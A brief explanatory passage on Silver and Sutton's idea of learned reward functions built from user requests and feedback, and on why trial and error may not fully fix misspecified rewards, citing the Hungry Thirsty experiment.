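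Outside games, people rarely have an agreed definition of success to use as the reward. Silver and Sutton propose a neural network that turns a user's request into a reward. For "improve my fitness", it might combine heart rate, sleep and steps, then adjust the combination based on the user's satisfaction. People would design less of the reward by hand, but their feedback would still have to correct any mistakes.

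Silver and Sutton expect trial and error to fix many badly chosen rewards, though they acknowledge it cannot guarantee perfect alignment. Participants in the Hungry Thirsty experiment could revise their rewards this way, but many still submitted rewards that favoured the wrong behaviour.
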